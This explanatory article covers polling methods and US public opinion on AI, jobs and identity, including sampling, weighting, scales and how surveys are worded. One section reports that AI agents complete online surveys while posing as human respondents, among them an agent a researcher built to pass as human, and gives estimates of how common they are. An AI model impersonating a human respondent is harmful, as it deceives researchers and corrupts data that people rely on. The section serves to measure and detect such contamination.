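# What surveys and online posts show about AI, work and human identity

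## What polls and online posts can measure

Researchers learn what the public thinks about artificial intelligence mainly by asking people questions or by collecting what people write online unprompted. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that nearly 60% relied on surveys, while 4.4% analysed social media.

Many of the resulting headlines are about work, and they can seem to contradict one another. In June 2026, 71% of US adults told Pew Research Center (2026), a nonpartisan American polling organisation, that AI would lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years. *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026) reports a February survey of 23,717 US employees by the polling firm Gallup, in which only 18% thought it very or somewhat likely that AI or automation would eliminate their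 own jobs within five years.

Pew and Gallup asked different questions. Pew asked about the whole country over two decades, and its respondents included retired people. Gallup asked only employees, and about their own jobs over five years. A country could lose one job in six, as the 71% expect, while five in six workers kept theirs. The gap persists when a single poll covers both subjects, as in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so differences between pollsters don't explain it.

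### Five attitudes

Headlines tend to merge at least five attitudes, including expecting fewer jobs overall and fearing for one's own job. A translator, for example, could expect fewer jobs overall without fearing for their own.

General concern is an overall judgement that AI is worrying or harmful, not tied to any particular harm. The translator might feel it after a week of news about AI and warfare, even if she has more commissions than she can handle. Expectation of job loss is the belief that AI will reduce the number of jobs in a country. She might expect call centres and accounts offices to lose jobs, and even welcome it because she thinks people work too much. Personal job insecurity is the belief or fear that one's own job will go. She might feel it because her agency may be about to close its translation desk, even if she expects AI to create plenty of other work in her country.

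Skill devaluation, which some writers call commoditisation, is the sense that an ability one still has and uses is worth less, in pay or esteem, because AI supplies it cheaply. A translator might have a secure job and plenty of work, but find that clients offer half the old rate or are no longer impressed that she knows Hungarian. Distinctiveness threat is the sense that AI makes humans less distinct from machines, and so less special. The translator could feel this even in retirement, with no job or fee at stake, when she reads a machine's version of a poem that once took her a month to translate.

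Biały and colleagues found that academic researchers also use perception, attitude, opinion, acceptance and trust interchangeably, though acceptance, for example, means a willingness to use AI. A translator who drafts with a chatbot every morning has accepted AI in that sense, but she may still hold all five attitudes.

Poll questions can also resemble one of the five without measuring it. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) at Elon University asked 1,005 US adults how AI would change various human capacities by 2035. Forty-three percent expected AI to do more harm than good to people's confidence in their native abilities, and 42 percent expected the same for self-identity, meaning and purpose. These are forecasts about people in general, so someone sure of her own worth could give both answers.

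### How a poll produces a number

Polls differ in how they recruit respondents. Pew uses a probability panel, a standing group of people recruited at random so that the results generalise to the population. According to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), Pew mails letters to addresses chosen at random from the US Postal Service's list, inviting the adult in each household with the next birthday. People cannot join without an invitation. An opt-in sample consists of people who volunteered, often for pay, after seeing an advertisement or joining a survey site.

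Pew recruits people at random, but only 12% answered its recruitment surveys. Of those it then invited to join its panel, 74% agreed. By June 2026, 40% of the joiners were still active, and 86% of the members Pew approached that month took part. Multiplied together, these rates give a cumulative response rate of 3%. How much this matters depends on whether the missing 97% think differently about AI from respondents who otherwise resemble them.

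Pollsters usually correct for unrepresentative samples by weighting the answers. Suppose adults under 30 make up a fifth of the population but a tenth of the respondents. The pollster counts each of their answers twice and everyone else's slightly less than once. Pew weights by age, sex, education, race, region, religion, party, internet use and 2024 vote, among other things. The usual technique is raking, in which the pollster adjusts the weights to fit one characteristic, then the next, and repeats the process until all of them fit. Raking cannot correct for differences that none of the characteristics captures. If people who dislike technology throw away letters from pollsters, whatever their age or party, they will still be underrepresented after weighting. Weighting by internet use and offering telephone interviews, as Pew does, presumably helps.

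Even a perfect random sample differs from the population by chance, and the margin of error shows how large that difference is likely to be. For a share p among n people, it is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 95% level, meaning that about 95 samples out of 100 give a result within that distance of the true figure. In June 2026, 52% of Pew's 3,488 respondents said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. The margin of error for that result is 1.96 × √(0.52 × 0.48/3,488) = 0.0166, or about 1.7 percentage points.

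Pew's published margin of error is 1.8 points. For the Elon poll of 1,005 people, the formula gives a margin of at most about 3.1 points, but the published margin is 3.5 because the poll is weighted. When some answers count for more than others, a sample carries less information than its size suggests, which pollsters call the design effect. About 780 equally weighted people would give the same 3.5-point margin, so weighting reduced the Elon poll's effective sample size by more than a fifth.

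The same arithmetic applies to changes over time. Pew's figure for general concern was 50% in 2025 and 52% in 2026. If the two figures have similar margins of error, a gap of less than about 2.5 points could easily be due to chance. The share of people who expect fewer jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026, which is well outside that range.

Whether a poll finds that most Americans think AI does more harm than good can also depend on how it asks the question. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 55% of Americans expected AI to be mostly harmful in their own daily lives, and 34% expected it to be mostly beneficial. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) added the option of equal amounts of harm and good, which 52% chose, while 39% chose harm and 9% chose good. Gallup also asked about society in general rather than people's own daily lives, so the extra option may not account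 for the whole difference.

Forced-choice questions, which make respondents pick one of two opposed statements, are also hard to interpret when each statement contains several ideas. In June 2026, Ipsos (2026) asked 1,533 people to choose between two views of AI in workplaces. By 67% to 30%, they chose the statement that it will make the worker experience worse by eliminating jobs and increasing pressure to be productive. Someone who expects the pressure but no job cuts has only that statement to choose, so the 67% does not measure how many people expect job losses.

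To check such things, a reader needs the topline, the document in which a pollster lists each question's exact wording, the answer options and the percentages. Pew's topline shows that it switches the order of "more excited" and "more concerned" between respondents, because careless respondents tend to pick an option near the top. It also shows that the 2021 question had a different preamble, about "artificial intelligence computer programs". The change matters little here, since the big rise in concern, from 38% to 52%, came between December 2022 and summer 2023, when the question already had its present wording.

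Gallup asks workers how likely they are to lose their own job to new technology, automation, robots or AI (Fortune, 2026). The 18% who answer "very likely" or "somewhat likely" can include people worried about warehouse robots. Makridis, in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, puts the "very likely" group at 3% to 4% in most Gallup waves since 2023. Saying that one worker in five expects to lose their job would therefore overstate the result.

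### What a scale adds to a single question

A respondent can misread a question or answer it in a bad mood, and researchers can't tell this from the answer alone. Psychologists therefore use scales, which are sets of statements on one theme. They ask people to rate each statement, for example from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and combine the ratings into a score, so that errors in single answers partly cancel out.

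Cronbach's alpha, which normally runs from 0 to 1, measures how closely the answers to a set of survey questions are related. With k questions whose average correlation is r, alpha is roughly kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). At an average correlation of 0.4, a single question has a reliability of 0.4, three questions have 0.67 and twelve have 0.89.

*Attitudes toward artificial intelligence and its application in psychotherapy* reports an alpha of 0.66 for the three fear items of a short scale called ATAI. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence–Based Precision Mental Health Technologies Among Psychology Trainees* reports 0.89 for a 12-item scale of general attitudes and 0.94 for a 21-item scale of AI anxiety. All three values imply an average correlation between items of about 0.4, which suggests that the longer scales have higher alphas mostly because they have more items.

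Some scales also measure positive and negative feelings separately, where a single question would combine them. The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale has 12 positive items and 8 negative ones, such as "I find Artificial Intelligence sinister", and gives each set its own score. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* reported alphas of 0.91 and 0.85 for the two sets. In Pew's poll, 37% said they were equally concerned and excited. That group may include people with strong hopes and strong fears as well as people who hardly care, and two scores would distinguish them.

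A high alpha shows that a scale's items move together, but not that they measure the attitude in the headline. *Identifying Barriers Hindering the Acceptance of Generative AI as a Work Associate* (2025) introduces its own scale and objects that the items in existing ones are too general for a specific kind of AI, such as the generative tools people now use at work. The same criticism applies to the five attitudes, because whether the translator finds AI sinister tells us little about whether she worries about her fee.

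### False and machine-written answers

Much behavioural research now recruits through online platforms, which usually rely on opt-in samples. Courtney Kennedy, Pew Research Center's head of methods, acknowledges in its *Q&A* on the future of polling that opt-in polls can match probability polls when the aim is only to measure what all adults think about a topic. But they do badly on young adults and rare behaviours.

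Bogus answers in online opt-in polls come mostly from people who click through for the reward. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) asked 11,114 opt-in respondents in November 2024 four questions whose true answer was almost certainly no. Ten percent said they had visited the International Space Station, and 18% answered yes to at least one of the four. These respondents were especially likely to say they were under 30 or Hispanic, which Mercer thinks was often false. This matters for polls about AI because young people's views have drawn particular attention. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reported that 55% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited. That figure came from a probability panel, and it would deserve much less trust if it had come from an opt-in sample.

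*Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three newer problems for surveys: people who use a chatbot to help with their answers, AI agents (programs that act on their own) that complete a survey when someone gives them the link, and agents that maintain an identity inside a survey panel without human involvement.

There is good evidence that some people use chatbots to answer online surveys. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) logged keystrokes and pasted text during a survey about drones in summer 2025. Signs of chatbot use appeared in under 10% of responses on Prolific, a site that recruits paid study participants, and in over 80% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The study had only 250 participants and could not confirm any single case with certainty. But a journal review, *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination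 in Online Research*, also puts reported use near one third in text-heavy crowd work. Asking people not to use AI brought detected use to zero on Prolific, while blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk made the data worse.

Autonomous agents are harder to count. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built one that could pass as a human respondent. Andrew Gordon, a researcher at Prolific, and colleagues looked for agents among 5,200 respondents on ten platforms. They report rates of 11% to 16% on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% everywhere else (*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*). The suspected agents looked more like scripted bots, and poor answers from humans did several times more damage to the data. Prolific paid for the study and outsiders cannot examine its detector, so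 Westwood says nobody can verify the result, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. The participants also had high approval ratings, which probably lowered the count.

*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* gives a rival estimate. It found that between 6% and 41% of participants failed its AI tests, depending on which of seven platforms they came from. Of the people the researchers tested in person, 2.4% failed, so the lowest platform rate is not far above the false-alarm rate, but the highest is disastrous. By either estimate, the choice of platform matters a great deal. Gordon told Retraction Watch that it was hard to predict even a couple of months ahead.

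In research on attitudes to AI, this contamination is partly circular, because chatbots may be writing some of the answers about chatbots. Earlier studies that Xu and Malkin cite found machine answers less varied and more positive than human ones. Volunteers who answer honestly can also skew results. The Sentience Institute, which runs a survey series on AI and morality, compared a Prolific sample with a nationally representative one from Ipsos. The Prolific users saw lower risks from AI, even after the researchers controlled for demographic differences.

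Probability panels are much less exposed to this kind of cheating, mainly because it pays so little. Kennedy estimates that a fraudster with five bot accounts could make $30,000 a month from opt-in surveys, while a member of Pew's panel who let AI answer would make about $22. Kennedy acknowledges that panel members could still use AI.

### From a post to a data point

To study online posts, a researcher chooses a forum, a period and some search terms, and downloads the matching posts, such as one from a woman whose agency now sends her machine drafts to correct. A person or a program then labels each post, for example as for AI, against it or neutral, and the researcher counts the labels. Usually the post is the unit, so a member who writes 40 times counts 40 times, and people who only read are not counted. The posts are not a random sample, so a margin of error for the whole public would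 be meaningless. Posters also choose their own subjects and write for an audience that might praise or mock them. Pollsters ask people who had never thought about the subject, and 14% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure what AI would do to jobs. People like that rarely post on forums. But posts can include things no pollster thought to ask about, such as a translator's account of doing as much work as before at half the rate.

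## General concern about AI

Pollsters usually measure general concern with a single broad question. Since 2021, Pew has asked US adults six times how they feel about AI's growing role in everyday life. They can answer that they are more excited, more concerned, or both equally. Someone who answers "more concerned" may be thinking of faked videos or of human extinction, and the answer doesn't show which. It also doesn't show whether they fear for themselves or for other people, or how soon they expect the harm.

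People's expectations of AI also differ widely by area, which a single broad question doesn't show. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report on two waves of a probability-panel survey, found that 39% of US adults expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years and 18% expected a positive one. When the centre asked about 13 separate areas, 57% expected a positive impact on medical research and 69% expected a negative impact on personal privacy.

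Answers to broad questions also don't always change when answers to specific ones do. Between the two waves, which were about four months apart, opposition to new data centres in respondents' own area rose from 49% to 61%. The share expecting a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change within the margin of error. Most respondents took part in both waves.

### The jump in 2023

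According to Pew Research Center's *Attitudes about AI* (2026), 37% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022. That share rose to 52% by early August 2023 and has hardly changed since, at 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026. The share who were more excited than concerned fell from 18% to 9% over the whole period.

Most of the 2023 rise in concern seems to have come from people who had been equally concerned and excited. That group shrank by ten points, and the excited group shrank by five. Pew ran its 2022 survey about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT and the next one less than eight months later. Publicity about chatbots is therefore an obvious possible explanation, but Pew did not ask people why they felt as they did.

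The growing share of people who had heard a lot about AI does not explain the rise in concern between 2022 and 2023. That share grew from 26% to 33%, but these people were less concerned than others, so the change would have lowered the national figure by about a point if each group had kept its 2022 views. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023), based on 11,201 adults, reports that concern rose from 31% to 47% among people who had heard a lot about AI and by 19 points, to 58%, among those who had heard a little.

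Gallup's respondents became less negative about AI after 2023 and then more negative again, while Pew's barely changed. In May 2026, Gallup and Bentley University surveyed 3,270 members of Gallup's probability panel online, and 39% said AI does more harm than good to society. That share was 40% in 2023 and 31% in 2025.

Both sets of results can be right. Someone can stop believing that AI does net harm and still be more concerned than excited about it. Pew's question also compares concern with excitement, so a person who was mildly worried in 2025 and badly frightened in 2026 gives the same answer both times. The Quinnipiac University Poll, which asks about harm and good in people's own daily lives, found a shift similar to Gallup's over the past year. The share expecting more harm rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. The share expecting more good fell by only four points, while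 the share with no opinion fell by seven, so some of the increase may come from people who previously had no opinion.

### How answer options change the picture

Pew Research Center used a different question in February 2026, asking 5,119 adults to rate AI's likely impact over the next 20 years (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). The five-point scale ran from very positive to very negative, with "equally positive and negative" in the middle and a separate "not sure" option. Sixteen percent expected a positive impact on society and 40% a negative one. When rating the impact on themselves, 23% expected a positive one, 31% expected a negative one, and 19% were not sure.

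Some pollsters offer no middle option. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports an October survey, carried out with the Washington Post and Ipsos, in which 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. The table lists these results from least to most positive.

| Survey, 2026 | What people judged | Positive | Middle answer | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
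| Pew Research Center, June | Excited or concerned about AI in daily life | 9% | 37% | 52% |
| Gallup, May | Good or harm to society | 9% | 52% | 39% |
| Pew Research Center, February | Impact on society over 20 years | 16% | 31% | 40% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Impact on the US over 10 years | 18% | 35% | 39% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March | Good or harm in daily life | 34% | Not offered | 55% |
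| ABC News, October | Good or bad for society | 42% | Not offered | 57% |

The negative share ranges from 39% to 57%, but the positive share ranges from 9% to 42%. People who lean towards optimism seem to choose a middle answer more readily than people who lean towards pessimism. The October survey offers some support for this, since only 2% of its respondents called AI "extremely good" for society and 17% called it "extremely bad". Most of the 42% approved only mildly. The number of answer options may matter too. Pew's February respondents could choose "somewhat positive", while a mild optimist in Gallup's survey had to choose between "more good than harm" and "equal amounts".

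The surveys in the table also differ in subject, wording and month, so the table can't isolate the effect of a middle option. To do that, a pollster would have to ask two random halves of one sample the same question, one half with the option and the other without it. Still, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five probability surveys, using most of the same data, and found more negative than positive views in every one. That conclusion is much safer than any single ratio of pessimists to optimists, which is nearly six to one in Pew's June figures and less than one and a half to one in its October figures.

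Questions that ask people to weigh good against bad, as Pew's and Gallup's do, also hide mixed feelings. Quinnipiac asked about excitement and concern separately, and found that 35% of adults were very or somewhat excited about AI and 80% were very or somewhat concerned. These add up to 115%, so at least 15% were both. On Pew's question, those people have to report which feeling is stronger or say they are equal. Pew's 52% is the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited. Many of the others are concerned too, so "52% of Americans are concerned about AI" is a misreading.

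### What an index adds up

*Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes an index that the news site Axios and the polling company CivicScience launched in October 2026. The index combines responses to six statements into one score from 0 to 100. Four statements concern AI's effects on quality of life, society, jobs and economic growth, and the other two concern support for developing AI and for building new data centres. More than 7,300 adults responded online, and the score was 41.8.

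Each statement's net score is the percentage of positive responses minus the percentage of negative ones. Faster economic growth scored +10, the only one of the six above zero, and more jobs scored −30.4. Berkowitz gives no formula for combining the six scores. The obvious method would be to average them and rescale the result so that −100 becomes 0 and +100 becomes 100. On that assumption, the combined score of 41.8 corresponds to an average net score of −16.4. If all six count equally, the four scores that Berkowitz does not report would average −19.5, which fits the report that all four were negative.

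A score of 42 doesn't mean that 42% of Americans like AI. The same score could come from a public that is mildly negative about everything or from one that is enthusiastic about growth and very negative about jobs. The scores for growth and jobs are 40 points apart, but the index doesn't show this gap.

The index is also a poor measure of general concern because it includes specific subjects such as data centres. If opposition to data centres keeps rising as it did in the Annenberg surveys, the index will fall even if people's overall view of AI stays the same. In a March Quinnipiac poll, 72% of people who opposed an AI data centre in their community gave electricity costs as part of the reason. A jump in power bills could therefore lower a score that readers take to be about the technology. Berkowitz does not say how CivicScience recruited its respondents, so the large sample does not guarantee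 that they resemble the public.

### The survey in which 79% were positive

In MIT Media Lab's *State of AI & Human Flourishing 2026* (2026), 79% of 1,025 Americans reported that AI had a positive overall influence on their lives. The figures were 64% for work and 67% for personal life, and only about 4% reported a negative influence in each case. These results contrast sharply with Pew's 9%.

The lab published its results without the recruitment method, weighting or answer options. In *State of AI & Human Flourishing*, Poonsiriwong calls the project a pilot survey of how different kinds of AI use, from coding assistants to companions, relate to measures of flourishing. Such a survey needs people who use AI in many ways, and they may not be representative of the country. If the lab recruited them through a site that pays people to take surveys, they may also have been unusually relaxed about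 AI, as the Sentience Institute found Prolific's users to be.

The lab's question also differed from most of those in the table, which are about society or the future. It asked people how AI's influence on them had felt so far. This can't explain the whole gap, because YouGov asked almost the same thing and got a very different answer. In YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), 2,177 US citizens judged how various technologies had affected their own lives. For AI, 30% said positively, 35% neither positively nor negatively, and 26% negatively. YouGov also uses an opt-in panel, though it publishes its weighting and answer options.

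If everyone in the MIT survey used AI, and no non-user in the country felt any benefit from it, the survey's 79% would equal between 39% and 51% of all adults. The lower figure uses Pew's estimate that about 49% of adults use chatbots. The higher one uses a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), the report on that survey, found that 65% had used a large language model in the past week. The resulting range is much nearer YouGov's 30% but still above it, and a user-only sample would not obviously explain why so few reported harm. The answer options or the way participants volunteered probably account for some of the remaining difference. Until the lab gives those details, the 79% describes only its 1,025 participants and is not an estimate of public opinion comparable to Pew's 52%.

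### Why use and concern can rise together

Americans are using AI more. According to Pew, 33% of adults had ever used a chatbot in 2024, and 49% said in February 2026 that they use one. The 2026 question leaves out people who tried a chatbot once and gave up, so the true rise is probably larger. The share who use ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 44% in 2026. Rainie and Anderson's estimate of AI use rose from 52% in early 2025 to 65%.

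Growth in AI use may not be steady. In the Annenberg surveys, the share using AI almost every day fell from 22% to 16% between the spring and summer waves, perhaps partly because of the summer holidays. Over several years, though, use has clearly risen, while concern has risen or stayed high.

Experience with AI may give people reasons to worry. Among the language-model users in Rainie and Anderson's survey, 51% said they felt lazy or as if they were taking shortcuts at least some of the time, 39% said they were growing too dependent on AI for answers, and 22% said they had felt manipulated. In Quinnipiac's poll, 50% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything.

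People who use AI more are generally less negative about it. In the summer Annenberg survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 40% of light users and 29% of heavy users. Gallup has found the same pattern internationally, but its senior scientist Pablo Diego-Rosell says in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) that the data don't show which causes which. Using AI may make people less worried, or less worried people may be more willing to use it. The second explanation seems to account for at least part of the pattern, since 54% of adults who don't use chatbots told Pew that concern about their personal information was a major reason they don't.

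Even if using AI does make people less worried, wider use would lower national concern only slowly. About a fifth of Annenberg's respondents did not use AI. If they all became light users and adopted light users' opinions, the share of adults expecting a negative impact would fall from 39% to about 36%, a drop that a few months of bad news could easily reverse.

Another explanation is that people do not always choose to use AI. Pew Research Center's *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 60% of adults read the AI summaries that search engines show automatically above their results. It also found that 38% of employed adults use chatbots for tasks at work, though Pew did not ask whether their employers required it. A quarter of chatbot users said they enjoyed using them "not too much" or "not at all", which suggests that some use is not voluntary. But half of chatbot users use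 them for fun, which is voluntary. Unchosen use can therefore explain why some worried people use AI, but not most of the growth in use.

The best-supported explanation is that people find AI useful personally but fear its effect on everyone else. Pew found that 61% of chatbot users say chatbots help their productivity and 9% say they hurt it. In the October survey that ABC News reports, 50% of adults called AI good for them personally and 42% called it good for society. Pew's February respondents were also less negative about their own future than about society's. A freelance designer who uses AI to finish her invoices in half the time can reasonably say it benefits her and still expect it to spread lies online.

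People's views of AI's effects on society and on their own lives seem to differ more about harm than benefit. In YouGov's figures, almost the same share called the effects positive for their own lives (30%) as for society (29%), but 44% called them negative for society and only 26% for themselves. Most of that difference came from more people answering "neither" about their own lives. People may be right that the harm falls mostly on others, or they may notice it less in their own lives.

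YouGov found the same gap for social media, which 53% called negative for society and 30% negative for their own lives. For computers, both figures were 5%. Many Americans have used social media constantly for years while considering it bad for society, so they may well treat AI the same way.

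## Expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs

McClain and Park note that job loss was already one of the main reasons Americans were concerned about AI in 2021. But expecting fewer jobs is only a forecast about a country, and a pollster would record the same answer from people who may feel relief about it as from people who may dread it.

The forecast is also vague about size. Someone who expects the country to lose 1% of its jobs and someone who expects it to lose half would both answer "fewer jobs". A fall in jobs doesn't have to raise unemployment, which counts only people who want work and cannot find it. If enough people retire, a country can lose jobs while everyone who wants one still has one.

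### How American pollsters ask

In recent American polls, the share of people who expect job losses ranges from 42% to 83%. The lowest figure is from an online survey of 1,000 registered voters reported by Napolitan News Service (2025), and the highest is from Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026). Verasight's *68% of Americans expect AI to cause widespread job losses* (2026) reports a poll in which 1,000 people said how far they agreed with a statement. The table also includes the Pew and Gallup figures. Quotation marks show a pollster's exact words, and a dash means the pollster's summary does not give the other answers.

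| Poll | What respondents judged | Horizon | Expect losses | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Napolitan News Service, July 2025 | Whether AI will eliminate more jobs than it creates | None given | 42% | 24% disagree, 36% not sure |
| Verasight, May 2026 | "AI will cause widespread job losses for American workers" | 10 years | 68% | 21% neutral, 11% disagree |
| McClain and Park for Pew, June 2026 | Whether AI "will lead to" more or fewer jobs in the US | 20 years | 71% | 10% not much difference, 5% more jobs, 14% not sure |
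| Gallup and Bentley University, May 2026 | Whether AI will reduce the number of US jobs | 10 years | 79% | – |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center, October 2026 | Whether AI will eliminate more jobs than it creates | None given | 83% | – |

Napolitan and the Elon University centre asked about the same thing, but their results differ by 41 points. Some of the gap may be a real change in opinion, since the polls were more than a year apart, and some may be due to differences between registered voters and all adults. However, 36% of Napolitan's respondents said they were not sure, and about two-thirds of the rest expected a net loss of jobs. Leaving out the 14% who were not sure in Pew's poll raises its figure from 71% to 83%, the same as Elon's. The exact match is partly luck, but an explicit "not sure" option can clearly move a result by ten points or more.

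Pollsters also differ in whether they ask about gross or net job losses. Verasight's respondents could agree that AI will cause widespread job losses while expecting it to create just as many jobs elsewhere, which makes the statement easier to accept than Pew's "fewer jobs". Agree-or-disagree questions also tend to get more agreement because some people agree with whatever statement they see. But the strong word "widespread" and the neutral option, which a fifth of respondents chose, may have reduced agreement.

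The time horizon seems to matter less than one might expect. Pew's 20-year question produced a share eight points lower than Gallup's ten-year question. A longer horizon should produce a higher share, because people who expect AI to cut jobs within ten years have little reason to expect those jobs back within 20. LatestLY (2026) reports that in a Fox News poll in March, 60% of registered voters expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates over five years. That is lower than the other 2026 figures, which fits the shorter horizon, but Fox polled only voters. Here too, isolating the effect would require asking random halves of one sample about different horizons.

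### What has really changed

Comparisons over time are safer when a pollster repeats a question. McClain and Park report that the share expecting fewer jobs rose by seven points between 2024 and 2026. The share expecting more jobs stayed at 5%, while "will not make much difference" fell from 14% to 10% and "not sure" fell from 16% to 14%. Among people who gave a view, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 77% to 83%, so the change is not just due to more people having an opinion.

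Pew's figures do not show when in those two years people changed their minds, but Gallup's suggest that it was recent. The share of Gallup's respondents who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs was 75% before 2025, 73% in 2025 and 79% in 2026. The two organisations use different questions and different panels, so their agreement on the direction is good evidence that Americans have become more pessimistic about jobs. Most of the differences between the polls in the table are not evidence of a change in opinion.

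### The public and the experts

Pew has also put its jobs question to people who work on AI. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy et al., 2025) compares 5,410 US adults, surveyed in August 2024, with 1,013 experts, surveyed between August and October. The researchers found the experts by listing authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences and keeping those who lived in the US and confirmed that their work related to AI. They did not weight the experts' answers because no one knows the make-up of the whole profession, so those results represent only the experts who replied.

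Sixty-four percent of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years, compared with 39% of the experts. Nineteen percent of the experts expected more jobs and 33% expected little difference. The researchers then asked about ten occupations, asking each half of the sample about five of them. The table gives the share who expected fewer jobs in each occupation.

| Occupation | Public | AI experts |
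|---|---|---|
| Cashiers | 73% | 73% |
| Factory workers | 67% | 60% |
| Journalists | 59% | 60% |
| Software engineers | 48% | 50% |
| Musicians | 45% | 35% |
| Teachers | 43% | 31% |
| Truck drivers | 33% | 62% |
| Mental health therapists | 29% | 27% |
| Medical doctors | 28% | 18% |
| Lawyers | 23% | 38% |

Averaged across the ten occupations, 45% of the public and 45% of the experts expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. The groups disagree about particular occupations, but the experts are generally more optimistic only when asked about the whole economy. They may expect AI to create work in occupations that were not on the list. The ten occupations are not a representative sample of American jobs, though, and the public was more often unsure. Leaving out people who were unsure raises the averages to 55% for the public and 48% for the experts, but this 7-point gap is still much smaller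 than the 33-point gap on the national question.

Experts and the public also seem to draw different conclusions about jobs from what AI can do. McClain and colleagues asked whether AI would already do certain tasks better than the people paid to do them. On medical diagnosis, 41% of experts said yes, compared with 26% of the public, but the experts were less likely to expect fewer doctors. They may think that doctors will use the better tool, or that people will want more medical care once it is cheaper. On driving people around, 51% of experts said yes, compared with 19% of the public, and the experts were nearly twice as likely to expect fewer truck drivers.

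The experts may still be wrong about the total number of jobs. Their expertise is in AI, and whether a cashier's lost job leads to a new one elsewhere is a question about economics. They may also be inclined towards optimism, since 76% expected AI to benefit them personally. One expert Pew interviewed was far more pessimistic, predicting perhaps ten new jobs for every thousand lost. The experts' answers are also now two years old. The public has become more pessimistic since then, and the experts may have too.

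### Whether information changes the forecast

Polls can show that opinion has changed but not why. Several experiments have tested how forecasts about AI and work affect opinion by giving random groups different texts and comparing their answers.

UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarises a survey of 2,440 US adults by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang. Three groups read that experts expected AI capable of replacing workers in many professions to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060 respectively, while a control group read no timeline. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), respondents then estimated when their own and other people's jobs would be automated, and said how worried they were and which policies they supported. The survey took place in March 2024, so 2026 was less than three years away.

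Shorter timelines did not generally increase concern about job loss, and respondents barely changed their estimates of when it would happen. Only the 2060 group was significantly more worried than the control group. Menon and Zhang suggest that a distant date may have seemed more believable, though one significant result out of three could also be chance. When they combined the three groups, reading any timeline modestly increased concern about unemployment caused by technology, but it did not increase support for a universal basic income, job retraining or limits on automation.

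An experiment of this size can miss small effects. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. On a yes-or-no question that splits people about evenly, two groups of that size would have to differ by nearly six percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. So the results rule out a large effect of the date but not one of two or three points.

Political messages may have more effect than dates. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a made-up political statement about AI and automation that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced, and a control group read none. All then wrote arguments for or against government action, which the researchers classified with a language model. The pessimistic statement raised the share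 who mentioned job losses by 12.1 percentage points and the balanced one raised it by 5.5, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.9.

These effects do not show that anyone changed their forecast. Battiston and colleagues measured expectations about employment before people read the statements. Afterwards they measured whether job losses came to mind as a reason for action, and a pessimistic text can bring job losses to mind simply by mentioning them. The pessimistic statement also raised support for government action by 6.7 points, unlike the timelines in Menon and Zhang's study. But the statement included a promise of policies to protect workers, so readers were responding to a proposal as well as a prediction.

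The same survey suggests that many people make their forecasts with little knowledge of the technology. Even with a reward for correct answers, only 24% said that language models such as ChatGPT work by prediction, rather than by following set rules or replicating the human brain. Random guessing among the three options would have produced about 33%.

Reassuring information can also reduce concern about automation, as Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) found when they gave randomly chosen respondents in the US and Germany scientific findings on its likely effects on the labour market. The first version of the paper appeared in July 2022, before ChatGPT, so the same findings might reassure people less today. The information's effect on the policies respondents wanted depended on their prior beliefs, and some effects went in opposite directions. In earlier experiments by Zhang, described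 by the Berkman Klein Center (2019), raising awareness of automation did not increase support for policies to prepare workers.

Wording alone seems to have little effect on people's views of AI. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) analysed 815 responses from people recruited through Prolific. Participants read articles and answered questions before and after, including whether AI would match human doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years. Most read neutral articles that described AI either in human terms, such as "how they think", or in mechanical ones, and the choice of language made little or no difference. Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic dangers from AI, and their views changed substantially. The researchers measured views minutes after the reading and asked about AI's abilities rather than the number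 of jobs.

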